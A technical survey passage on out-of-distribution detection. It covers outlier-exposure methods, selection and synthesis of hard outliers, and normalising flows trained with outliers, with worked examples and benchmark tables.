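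Another approach applies the loss to the network's features instead of its class predictions. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RecOE, which learns two subspaces of the feature space, one capturing the main directions in which ID features vary and the other doing the same for outlier features. In principle this is principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data by a few directions, but RecOE trains the directions and the network together.

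The method first scales each feature vector to length one. For each subspace $j$ (ID or outlier), it subtracts the average of that group's features, which gives $\hat z_j$, and measures how much of the vector the subspace fails to reproduce:

$$e_j(x) = \lVert \hat z_j - U_j U_j^\top \hat z_j \rVert^2.$$

The columns of the matrix $U_j$ are the learned directions. In the sign convention used here, the outlier score is $e_{\text{ID}}(x) - e_{\text{out}}(x)$. For example, a two-dimensional feature space could have the horizontal axis as its ID subspace, the vertical axis as its outlier subspace, and both averages at zero. The feature vector (0.8, 0.6) then has an ID error of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and an outlier error of $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Its score is −0.28, so it looks more like an ID input.

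RecOE adds three terms to the classification loss. The first makes each subspace reproduce its own group well. The second penalises any input that the opposite subspace reproduces with an error below a margin $m$, and the third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. Training starts with a few directions and adds more later, because poorly estimated directions could disrupt early training. The only extra storage is two small matrices.

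Shen and colleagues report large improvements over recent methods on several benchmarks. However, the score can miss a feature vector that neither subspace can reproduce, because both errors are large and their difference may be close to zero. In three dimensions, with the two subspaces as before, the vector (0, 0, 1) has an error of 1 in both and a score of 0. An outlier unlike anything in training could therefore look less suspicious than one that resembles the training outliers. The ID error would still be large, so a developer could check it separately.

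## Selecting hard outliers and generating new ones

Most outliers in a large random set stop being useful early in training. With a background class, the gradient on the background logit is proportional to one minus the background probability, so an outlier with a background probability of 0.99 contributes a fiftieth as much as one with a probability of 0.5. In energy training, an outlier whose energy is already above the upper margin contributes nothing. Adding more random outliers mostly adds easy ones like these. *POEM* (Ming, Fan and Li, 2022) tripled the number of random outliers for an energy-trained CIFAR-100 network. The share of test outliers the network accepted barely changed, from 19.25% to 19.19%, while training time rose from 5.0 to 8.9 hours.

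The outlier training set may also have no examples near the test outliers, and selection cannot add them. Developers can instead alter the outliers they have or generate new ones from the ID data. Except where noted, the percentages below are FPR95, which here means the share of outliers accepted as ID.

### Selecting outliers near the boundary

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, train a classifier with a background class and choose new training outliers before every pass through the data:

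1. Draw 400,000 random images from the outlier pool.
2. Compute the background probability of each image with the current network, and sort the images from lowest to highest.
3. Skip a fraction $q$ of the images at the start of the list, then keep the next 100,000.
4. Train on these outliers and the ID data for one pass, then start again.

The images at the start of the list are the hardest, because the network classifies them as ID. Some of them really are ID, since the pool was 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR images, and so contains near-copies of ID inputs. Chen and colleagues set $q$ to 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100, which skips the hardest 50,000 and 200,000 images, respectively.

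ATOM also prepares the detector for attacks. An attacker can change an outlier's pixels slightly, in the direction that most lowers its background probability, and repeat this until the detector accepts the image. ATOM makes such changes to half of the outliers in each batch and trains the network to reject the altered images. Chen and colleagues also tested selection and adversarial training separately to measure the effect of each.

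| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered outliers | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered outliers | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 3.7% | 99.9% | 49.2% | 100.0% |
| Random outliers, adversarial training | 2.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% | 70.3% |
| Selected outliers, no adversarial training (NTOM) | 1.9% | 99.9% | 36.9% | 100.0% |
| ATOM | 1.7% | 20.6% | 32.3% | 38.7% |

Selection explains most of the improvement on unaltered CIFAR-100 outliers, but it doesn't protect against attack without adversarial training. Adversarial training alone gives some protection, and much more when the outliers are well chosen. It also gives partial protection against changes not used in training. Chen and colleagues made 75 corrupted versions of each test outlier, with effects such as blur, and counted the outlier as accepted if the detector accepted any of them. On CIFAR-10, ATOM accepted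 25.3% and Outlier Exposure 56.3%, but on CIFAR-100 ATOM accepted 93.2%. All these figures were measured under particular attacks and, unlike certified bounds, do not rule out stronger ones.

ATOM relies on the network's current estimate of which outliers are hard, and that estimate may be wrong. POEM accounts for this uncertainty by using Bayesian linear regression to fit a linear function $w^\top z(x)$ to the network's features, which gives a Gaussian distribution over the weights $w$ instead of a single best value. The regression targets are 3 for outliers and −3 for ID inputs, which correspond to outlier probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Before each pass through the data, POEM draws one $w$ from this distribution, computes $w^\top z(x)$ for 400,000 candidates, and keeps the 50,000 with values closest to zero. A candidate with a value of 0.2 (outlier probability 0.55) is likely to be kept,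 while one with a value of 4 (probability 0.98) is not. After a pass of energy training on the chosen outliers, POEM updates the distribution using features from the last four passes.

This procedure is called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling. If the data leave part of the boundary uncertain, different draws of $w$ place that part differently, so over time POEM trains on outliers that a single estimate would never select. On CIFAR-100, POEM accepted 15.1% of outliers, compared with 19.3% for energy training on random outliers and 20.0% for NTOM. NTOM uses a background class and POEM uses an energy loss, so the difference between their results can't be attributed to the sampling method alone.

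### Limits of hard outliers

Both methods assume that outliers near the boundary are the most informative. Chen and colleagues proved a version of this for Gaussian ID data, where such outliers reduce the number of ID examples needed for a robust detector. They also tested the assumption by varying the fraction $q$ of the hardest images that ATOM skips.

| Fraction skipped ($q$) | SVHN as ID data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
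|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

The hardest outliers worked best for house numbers, which have little in common with the pool, but they gave the worst result in the table for CIFAR-100, probably because many of those outliers showed ID categories. When Chen and colleagues replaced the pool with a shrunken version of ImageNet, which has far fewer near-copies of CIFAR images, skipping none of the hardest outliers was best for all three datasets. Selecting hard outliers therefore makes label errors in the pool more harmful, since an ID image mislabeled as an outlier looks like an especially hard one. The right fraction to skip is also difficult to find in advance. Chen and colleagues chose 0.5 for CIFAR-100 by validation, although 0.125 gave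 a lower error on the test outliers.

A detector trained on hard outliers can still miss noise images, even when the outliers are correctly labelled. Neighbouring pixels are unrelated in noise but related in photographs. Hard outliers are mostly realistic photographs, so training on them does little to teach the network this difference. This may explain why hard-example mining, which gives difficult outliers extra weight, helped Hendrycks and colleagues detect the hardest anomalies but not noise.

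Selecting outliers near the boundary does not guarantee better near-OOD detection. In *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested CIFAR-10 detectors on CIFAR-100 images. POEM, which selects outliers near the boundary, accepted 35.1% of these images as in-distribution, compared with 29.4% for ordinary Outlier Exposure, although POEM did better on average across the standard test sets. An outlier can be close to the boundary compared with the rest of its pool and still look quite different from the near-OOD inputs in a test.

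### Extending a real outlier set

Jingyang Zhang and others introduced MixOE in 2023 for classes that differ only in fine detail. It fills the space between ID inputs and outliers by taking a weighted average of an ID image and an outlier and mixing their target labels in the same proportion. With ten classes, an image that is 70% dog and 30% outlier has a target of 0.73 for "dog" and 0.03 for each of the other classes, because the outlier's label is spread evenly over all ten. Confidence should then fall gradually as an input moves away from the ID data.

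Mixing ignores what the network already knows. DivOE, from Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, instead looks for changes that make an outlier harder for the current network. Starting from a real outlier $x^{(0)}$, it repeats the step

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^{(t)} + a\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \ell_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\big).$$

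Here $\ell_{\text{OE}}$ is the Outlier Exposure loss. Each step changes every pixel by $a$ in the direction that raises this loss, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps the image within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Adversarial attacks use the same kind of calculation, but this method uses it to cover a wider range of outliers.

DivOE alters only some of the outliers in each batch. When Zhu and colleagues altered all of them, detection could get worse, which again suggests that a detector needs easy outliers too. With a very large $\epsilon$, DivOE performed only about as well as ordinary Outlier Exposure.

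**Training on the worst nearby distribution.** DAL, the method of Wang, Fang and colleagues, considers changes to the outlier distribution as a whole. It measures the difference between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one into the other. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, this is the distance between their means. A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ contains every distribution within distance $\rho$ of its centre.

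DAL places the centre at the distribution of training outliers, $D_{\text{train}}$, and minimises the loss for the worst distribution in the ball:

$$\min_w\Big[\hat R_{\text{ID}}(w) + \alpha \max_{W(D,\,D_{\text{train}})\le\rho} \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\,\ell_{\text{OE}}(w;x)\Big].$$

The first term is the average classification loss on ID examples, $w$ is the network's weights, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outlier loss. A duality theorem replaces the search over all distributions, which is impossible to do directly, with a separate search for each outlier. DAL searches for a change $p$ to the outlier's feature vector that maximises $\ell_{\text{OE}} - \gamma\lVert p\rVert_1$, where $\lVert p\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\gamma$ sets the penalty on large changes. DAL raises $\gamma$ if the average change exceeds $\rho$ and lowers it if the average is smaller.

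Let $R(w)$ be the expected classification loss on ID inputs plus $\alpha$ times the expected outlier loss on the test outliers, and let $R(w;\rho)$ be the same quantity for the worst distribution in the ball. Wang, Fang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the trained weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$R(\hat w) \le \min_w R(w;\rho) + \alpha L\,\max\{W(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}}) - \rho,\,0\} + \varepsilon(n,m).$$

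The middle term is the penalty for test outliers outside the ball, and it disappears if the ball is large enough to contain them. The last term comes from using a finite sample of $n$ ID examples and $m$ outliers. Under further conditions, it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt m$.

A larger ball also raises the first term. In the one-dimensional example from earlier, the difficult test outliers (mean −4) are 8 away from the training outliers (mean 4), while the ID data (mean 0) are only 4 away. Any ball that reaches the test outliers therefore also contains the ID distribution, and no network can both classify ID inputs confidently and give them uniform probabilities. The bound is useful only if the test outliers are closer to the training outliers than the ID data are, or at least not much further away.

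The proof assumes that both losses are bounded, that the outlier loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and that training finds the exact minimum of the objective, which neural network training is not guaranteed to do. The theorem also uses a fixed measure of distance, while DAL searches in a feature space that changes during training. Developers do not know the distance to the test outliers, so they cannot calculate the bound for a real system. The theorem explains why a moderate radius might help, but it does not guarantee how well a particular detector will perform.

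Two sets of experiments compare several of these methods on CIFAR-100. Wang, Fang and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers, while Zhu and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet to fine-tune classifiers that were already trained. Their test sets also differ, so only figures in the same column can be compared.

| Method | Wang, Fang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 43.1% | 27.7% |
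| Energy training | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Mining (ATOM in the first column, NTOM in the second) | 37.8% | 27.6% |
| POEM | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| MixOE | not tested | 35.3% |
| DivOE | not tested | 24.8% |
| DAL | 29.7% | not tested |

In both columns, POEM beats energy training on random outliers by only about 1.5 points, compared with about four in its own paper. Tiny ImageNet has just 100,000 training images, so there are fewer outliers to select from. DAL improves on Outlier Exposure by 13.5 points and DivOE by 2.9. DAL's improvement is uneven. It cut the share of house numbers accepted from 46.7% to 19.4%, but the share of Places365 scenes only from 54.3% to 49.4%. On CIFAR-10, where most methods already accepted few outliers, DAL and POEM were nearly equal, at 2.7% and 2.8%.

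DivOE can also be combined with selection. Adding it to POEM lowered the error from 26.5% to 25.1%. MixOE roughly matched Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 but did much worse on CIFAR-100. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weaker CIFAR-100 result to MixOE being designed for fine-grained tasks.

### Generating outliers from ID features

If no suitable outliers exist, a developer can generate artificial ones from the ID data. Generating them in feature space takes much less computation than generating images, because each outlier is only a vector. VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, samples from it, and uses the least likely samples as outliers. NPOS adds random noise to ID features that lie far from their neighbours, and so near the edge of the data, which avoids assuming that classes are Gaussian.

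In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) argue that these methods sample too narrow a region. VOS may also place outliers inside ID classes. Their method, HamOS, scales feature vectors to length one, so they lie on a sphere, and starts sampling at the midpoint between two neighbouring classes. It measures how outlying a point is by averaging its distances to the $k$-th nearest example in each of the two classes.

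From the starting point, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a ball rolling over a landscape whose low areas are far from both classes. The ball gets a random push, rolls for a few steps and stops at a new point. The method usually accepts this point as an outlier and pushes the ball again from there, but it rejects points that look much more like ID data than the midpoint did. The chain contains outliers at various distances from the ID classes, so the network trains on both easy and hard cases.

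Li and Zhang fine-tuned the same networks with each method. They also tested CIDER, which trains ID features to form compact, well-separated classes but uses no outliers. HamOS includes CIDER's loss by default.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 42.4% | 58.6% | 46.0% |
| NPOS | 14.4% | 51.4% | 50.4% |
| CIDER (no outliers) | 16.3% | 49.6% | 46.3% |
| HamOS | 10.5% | 46.7% | 44.6% |

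HamOS has the lowest error on all three datasets, but CIDER is close behind on the larger two. The synthetic outliers therefore seem to lower the error by two to six points, and much of HamOS's advantage over VOS on the CIFAR datasets may come from how it trains ID features. NPOS does worse than CIDER on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, so synthetic outliers do not always improve on good ID training.

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler generator aimed at near-OOD inputs. It first trains a classifier until its features reach neural collapse, a state in which the features of each class gather tightly around the class mean and all class means lie at about the same distance from the overall mean. It then uses weighted averages of features from two different classes as outliers. In an ideal collapsed network with ten classes, the midpoint between two class means is two thirds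 as far from the overall mean as the class means are. An extra output, removed after training, helps train the network to keep these averages close to the overall mean.

On near-OOD tests, BootOOD accepted 31.3% of outliers for CIFAR-10, 51.0% for CIFAR-100 and 53.0% for ImageNet-200. In the same comparison, the best competing methods that used no outliers accepted 34.5%, 54.8% and 57.1%. BootOOD's results depend on choosing a different detection score for each dataset. The length of the feature vector was by far the best score for CIFAR-10, but using it on CIFAR-100 led BootOOD to accept 98.8% of outliers. Wang, Qin and colleagues chose the scores using ID validation data, which cannot directly measure how well a score detects outliers, so a developer with no outliers could easily choose a bad score.

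### Generated and real outliers compared

In an early study, Hendrycks and colleagues compared real outliers with images from a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In the version they tested, the generator is also trained to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary. For CIFAR-10, the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector identified 95% of outliers was 32.3% after training without outliers and 37.3% after training with GAN images. Fine-tuning the GAN-trained network with real outliers reduced it to 11.8%. For CIFAR-100, the rates in the same order were 66.6%, 66.2% and 49.0%.

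The GAN might have done better with other settings. Its developers had tuned it separately for each kind of test outlier. Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and one network for all tests, because no one knows in advance which outliers a real system will receive.

Later methods that generate outliers in feature space still do worse than training on real outliers. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, VOS accepted 34.3% of outliers for CIFAR-10 and 70.9% for CIFAR-100, compared with 13.8% and 27.7% for Outlier Exposure with real images. BootOOD is stronger than VOS, but its near-OOD errors are still well above the 19.8% and 30.7% that *AOE* reports for Outlier Exposure with the same network design. Outlier Exposure had an advantage there, because its real outliers came from the same source as one of the test sets.

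Modern image generators can produce much more realistic outliers and place them in a chosen scene. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) used this to train detectors that draw boxes around objects in street photographs. ChatGPT supplied a list of objects that would be unusual on a street, and the image generator Stable Diffusion painted them onto the road or over existing objects. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, then checked each result and corrected its box. The detectors learned the new objects as one additional class.

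The metric is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a detector finds more objects with accurate boxes and few false alarms. On photographs of real road obstacles, the method reached 47.6%, compared with 1.4% for VOS and 11.3% for a detector trained only on ID objects. Most of this gap comes from how many obstacles each method found. VOS, which can only assess objects that the detector has already boxed, found 16 of the 557 obstacles, while the new method found 474.

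The experiments also show what made the generated images useful:

- **Amount.** A quarter of the altered images was enough for an average precision of 46.4% on road obstacles, compared with 48.7% for the full set.
- **Variety.** Removing the 20 object types that also appeared in the test sets cost one detector at most 1.5 points. For another detector the loss reached 3.6 points on one test, but removing 20 unrelated types cost it 4.1 points there. The detectors therefore benefited from the range of objects more than from having seen the right ones.
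- **Correct labels.** Stable Diffusion sometimes painted another car where it should have painted an outlier. Restoring the original image in 1,307 such cases raised average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

These results show that a detector trained on generated images can find real, unfamiliar objects, which detectors trained on the GAN images of 2018 did not do reliably. They do not show that generated images are better than real ones, because the main experiments include no detector trained on real outliers. The generated near-OOD images of Mukhoti and colleagues outperformed only narrow sets of real outliers, namely house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs. For ordinary image classification, a broad, clean set of real images remains the better-supported choice.

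### When the extra cost is justified

Selecting hard outliers makes most sense with a large pool and a network trained from scratch. In Ming and colleagues' experiments, POEM took 10.3 hours to train, compared with 7.4 hours for NTOM and 5.0 hours for energy training on random outliers. Stopping the selection early cut POEM's training time to 7.9 hours and lowered its AUROC on CIFAR-100 only from 97.8% to 97.3%. With a small pool or a short fine-tuning run, random outliers are a reasonable choice. Before selecting the hardest outliers, developers should check a sample of them for ID inputs. ATOM's adversarial training requires several extra calculations for each altered outlier, so it is worth using mainly if someone might deliberately disguise an input.

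DivOE and DAL suit a set of real outliers that is relevant but incomplete. Each step of DAL's search takes less compute because it changes features and only has to recompute the final layer, while DivOE changes pixels and has to run the whole network again after each change. Both need validation outliers to set the size of the changes.

Synthetic features are an option when no real outliers are available. But a developer should first try improving the ID training alone, since CIDER came within three points of HamOS on CIFAR-100 and within two on ImageNet-1K. Generating images takes more compute than synthesizing features, though developers can do it once before training. Image generation is most useful when outliers must appear in a particular setting, such as an animal on a road, where collecting enough real photographs would be slow or dangerous.

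## Training normalising flows with outliers

A density model can also learn from training outliers. Most work on this uses normalising flows, which compute an exact density for every input. Density models are attractive for detection because a density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so a model that gives high density to the ID data has less probability left for everything else. A discriminator has no such limit and can be confident wherever its training data don't constrain it. In practice, flows trained only on ID images can still fail badly, and training outliers correct part of the failure.

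### How a flow computes a density

A normalising flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns each input $x$ into a latent vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size. Training adjusts $f$ until the latent vectors of the ID data roughly follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of an input:

$$p(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right|.$$

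The determinant measures how much $f$ expands a small region around $x$. In one dimension, it is the slope of $f$. Suppose $f(x) = 2x - 6$. It maps 3.5 to 1, where the standard normal has a density of 0.242. An interval of width 0.01 around 3.5 becomes an interval of width 0.02 around 1, which has a probability of about 0.242 × 0.02, or 0.00484. The original interval has the same probability, so the density at 3.5 is about 0.00484 / 0.01, or 0.484. This flow represents a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5.

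For images, $f$ has to be flexible, easy to invert and have a determinant that takes little computation. RealNVP and Glow, two widely used flows, achieve this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ unchanged and computes

$$b' = (b + t(a)) \odot e^{s(a)},$$

where $s$ and $t$ are ordinary neural networks and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Since $a$ is still available afterwards, the flow can compute $s(a)$ and $t(a)$ again and undo the step. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the entries of $s(a)$. Later layers change the parts that earlier ones left alone, and training maximises the average log density of the ID data.

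For example, suppose the input is (1, 2) and the networks give $t = -1.5$ and $e^s = 2$ when $a = 1$. The output is (1, 1). If this is the only layer, the density is 0.242 × 0.242 × 2, or 0.117. In effect, the layer predicted from $a$ that $b$ would be 1.5, but it was 2. If the layer had predicted 1.9, the difference would have been only 0.1, and the layer could have multiplied it by 10 to reach the same output with five times the density. An image therefore gets a high density if the flow can accurately predict some of its pixels from the others.

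### Why likelihood alone fails

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained flows on CIFAR-10 and used low density as a sign of an outlier. With house numbers as the outliers, the AUROC was 6.0% for RealNVP and 5.5% for Glow, so the house number had the higher density in about 94% of pairs of a house number and a CIFAR-10 image. Flows trained on pictures of clothing also tended to give handwritten digits higher density, with AUROCs of 10.8% and 13.3%.

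Reversing the score would not solve the problem. When the same researchers trained flows on house numbers and tested them on CIFAR-10, the AUROCs were 98.4% and 99.1%. House numbers tend to get the higher density whichever dataset the flow was trained on.

Kirichenko and colleagues trace this to how coupling layers make predictions. Many of these layers divide an image's pixels in a chessboard pattern, so each pixel they predict has known neighbours. Neighbouring pixels have similar colours in almost any photograph, and a network can use this without recognising what the photograph shows. Photographs of house numbers often have large areas of a single colour, which makes their pixels especially easy to predict.

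Removing the known neighbours was not enough. In another experiment, each layer of a flow trained on clothing had to predict the top half of an image from the bottom half, or the reverse. The first layer predicted handwritten digits poorly, but the next two reproduced them almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about one half in the other and the second layer decoded it. Making the networks $s$ and $t$ much narrower limited this effect, and the clothing flow then gave digits a lower density than clothing. But with the same change, a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

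The training objective depends only on the density at the training images, so it does not rule out such solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, there is another that matches it on every training image and assigns arbitrarily high density to a chosen finite set of outliers. The architecture and training procedure therefore determine which outliers receive a high density.

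Researchers are still working on this problem. In *InFlow*, Kumar, Hanfeld and colleagues (2021) added an attention mechanism to a flow and reported reliable detection without training on outliers. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) also addresses it. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) states that deep generative models still do worse than dedicated discriminative ones, and proposes examining local parts of a flow instead of its overall density.

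### Why a perfect density would not be enough

A better density model might seem to be the answer. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect one could fail. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's decisions should not change when someone re-encodes the inputs invertibly, since this loses no information. Density violates the principle, as the earlier example of squaring pixel values showed. Le Lan and Dinh prove how severe the violation can be:

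- An invertible encoding can make the density the same everywhere. For a standard normal distribution, replacing each number by the probability of a smaller one turns 0 into 0.5 and 4 into 0.99997. Both then have a density of 1, although 4 was originally a rare value.
- For almost any positive score a person might choose, some invertible encoding makes the density of each input equal to that score. The encoding can therefore reverse the original ranking.
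- In two or more dimensions, an encoding can exchange the densities of an inlier and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Requiring the encoded data to follow a Gaussian distribution, for example, does not prevent this.

The same results apply to typicality tests, which accept an input if its log density is close to the average for ID data.

Their example with coloured pixels does not rely on a contrived encoding. Almost all the pixels are very dark, and about one in a thousand is white. The dark pixels are spread over a range of colours a thousand times larger than the white ones are, so both groups have the same density. A perfect density model would therefore not pick out the white pixels as anomalies, although a person would.

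These proofs show that the success of density-based detection depends on the choice of encoding, which the density itself cannot justify. They do not show that density fails in every encoding, and nobody normally encodes images to mislead a detector. The argument also assumes that ID inputs have nonzero density everywhere. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN occupy separate regions. If so, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give SVHN's house numbers zero density in any encoding, and the failures must come from estimation errors. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the regions overlap.

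For a developer, the two views lead to much the same conclusion, because a trained flow assigns some density to every image and its errors are hard to predict. Le Lan and Dinh recommend dividing the ID density by an explicit background density, because the ratio does not depend on the encoding. Choosing a background density requires an assumption about what outliers look like, which training outliers can supply.

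### Three ways to add outliers

**A margin between densities.** Hendrycks and colleagues adapted Outlier Exposure to PixelCNN++, the autoregressive density model introduced earlier. Let $\ell(x)$ be the negative log density of an image and $N$ the number of pixels. For each pair of an ID image and an outlier, the added loss is

$$\max\{0,\; N + \ell(x_{\text{in}}) - \ell(x_{\text{out}})\}.$$

The loss is zero when the outlier's negative log density is at least one unit per pixel higher than the ID image's. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 model with this loss for two passes through the data. The table shows the fine-tuned model's AUROC on several kinds of test outlier.

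| Test outliers | ID data only | With the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 15.8% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| Textures | 69.4% | 88.8% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Average of all eight test sets | 65.8% | 83.7% |

The density model no longer usually ranks house numbers above CIFAR-10 images, but it still detects the house numbers poorly. A threshold that flags 95% of them also rejects 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Outlier Exposure worked much better in the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, although that classifier also had class labels.

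Hendrycks and colleagues also improved text models, using a different loss that trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word or character in outlier text. The average AUROC rose from 81.2% to 99.2% for a model that predicts words, and from 77.5% to 86.3% for one that predicts characters.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the log density of one dataset and lower that of another. An outlier stops contributing to the loss once its log density falls below a fixed floor, which was −100,000 for colour images. The flows clearly separated each pair of datasets, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why flows usually fail to do this.

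The separation did not carry over to other outliers. A CIFAR-10 flow trained against faces gave house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10 images, and one trained against house numbers did the same for faces. Hendrycks and colleagues had used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers and improved detection on test sets absent from training. The two experiments used different models and losses, but the breadth of the outliers probably explains much of the difference in results, as it did for classifiers.

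Developers can also estimate the density ratio by training one flow on ID data and another on outliers. Robin Schirrmeister and colleagues did this in 2020, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers.

The ratio is least reliable far from both datasets, where neither flow had training examples. Suppose the true densities at some point are both 10⁻⁹, and the second flow's estimate is a thousand times too low. The ratio is then 1,000 instead of 1, and the input looks strongly ID. This problem is the main motivation for a method that trains a single flow on both datasets.

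### Learning the positive difference

Schmier, Koethe and Straehle (2022), in *Positive Difference Distribution for Image Outlier Detection using Normalizing Flows*, train a flow $p_\theta$ to give high density to ID data and low density to a broad set of outliers, which they call contrastive data. The loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_\theta(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -\int \big(p_{\text{in}}(x) - p_{\text{out}}(x)\big)\log p_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

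The best density depends on the sign of $p_{\text{in}}(x) - p_{\text{out}}(x)$. Where the difference is negative, lowering $p_\theta(x)$ always reduces the loss. Where it is zero, the density has no direct effect, but any probability placed there is unavailable elsewhere. Where it is positive, the loss is the same as for ordinary maximum likelihood training on data distributed in proportion to the difference. The best density is then that distribution itself, so overall the flow approaches

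$$p^*(x) = \frac{\max\{p_{\text{in}}(x) - p_{\text{out}}(x),\,0\}}{\int \max\{p_{\text{in}}(u) - p_{\text{out}}(u),\,0\}\,du}.$$

An example with three bins shows the consequences. Each input falls into one bin, and the model has to divide a total probability of one among the three.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ID inputs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of outliers | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
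| Difference | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Optimal probability | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of ID inputs to outliers | 6 | 1 | 1/6 |

The optimal density puts all the probability in bin 1. The 40% of ID inputs in bins 2 and 3 get zero, so the density cannot distinguish those two bins. The ratio ranks all three, so a developer who uses it can accept bins 1 and 2, which keeps 90% of ID inputs and rejects 60% of outliers. With the optimal density, accepting bin 2 means accepting bin 3 as well. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 82.5% for the ratio and 75% for the positive difference.

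Schmier and colleagues expect this to matter little with broad outliers, which are spread so widely that the ID density is nearly always higher than the outlier density at ID inputs. Giving the outlier term a smaller weight would also help. With a weight of one half, the differences become 0.55, 0.15 and −0.2, and the optimal probabilities are about 0.79, 0.21 and 0. Bin 2 now ranks above bin 3, but the 10% of ID inputs in bin 3 still get zero probability.

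**Why the loss needs a bound.** Training can approach the optimum above but never reach it. Suppose the model gives bins 2 and 3 a probability of $\epsilon$ each and bin 1 the rest. The loss is $-0.5\log(1-2\epsilon) + 0.5\log\epsilon$, which is about −2.3 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and −6.9 for $\epsilon = 0.000001$. It keeps falling as $\epsilon$ shrinks, even though the probability of bin 1 barely changes. Without a bound, training could therefore keep making outliers less probable while doing little to improve the fit to the ID data.

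Schmier and colleagues stop this by setting a floor on each outlier's log density in the loss, so outliers below the floor no longer affect training. In the bin example, a floor at a probability of 0.01 changes the optimum to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The few ID inputs in bins 2 and 3 keep the probabilities of those bins from falling further, but the two bins still have equal probability. If the floor is higher than all the ID densities, the outliers have no effect and the flow learns the ordinary ID density.

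For a new dataset, Schmier and colleagues recommend first training an ordinary flow, then setting the floor based on the log densities it assigns to the ID data, for example relative to their 10% quantile. In their test with cats from CIFAR-10 as ID data, the AUROC was the same for several floors.

**ID inputs among the outliers.** ID inputs in the outlier set do not change the optimum. If they make up a share $1-\mu$ of the set, the difference becomes $\mu(p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}})$, and dividing by the total removes the factor $\mu$. When the share is 90%, the differences in the three bins shrink to 0.05, 0 and −0.05, but the optimum is still 1, 0 and 0. Schmier and colleagues tested this with horses as ID data, and performance stayed almost constant with up to 90% horses in the outlier set. The performance of the ratio of two flows fell as the share of horses increased.

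### Results with contrastive flows

Schmier and colleagues apply their flow to features from MoCo instead of pixels. MoCo is a network trained on ImageNet without labels to match altered versions of the same photograph. They scale each vector of 128 features to length one, then add a little noise because the scaled vectors lie on a sphere and have no ordinary density. The training outliers are also ImageNet photographs. The table shows AUROC with all of CIFAR-10 as ID data.

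| Method | Training outliers | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain flow | No | 82.9% | 65.4% | 100.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | No | 83.8% | 89.6% | 99.9% |
| Flow with a margin loss | Yes | 81.3% | 65.0% | 99.9% |
| Ratio of two flows | Yes | 84.7% | 68.3% | 100.0% |
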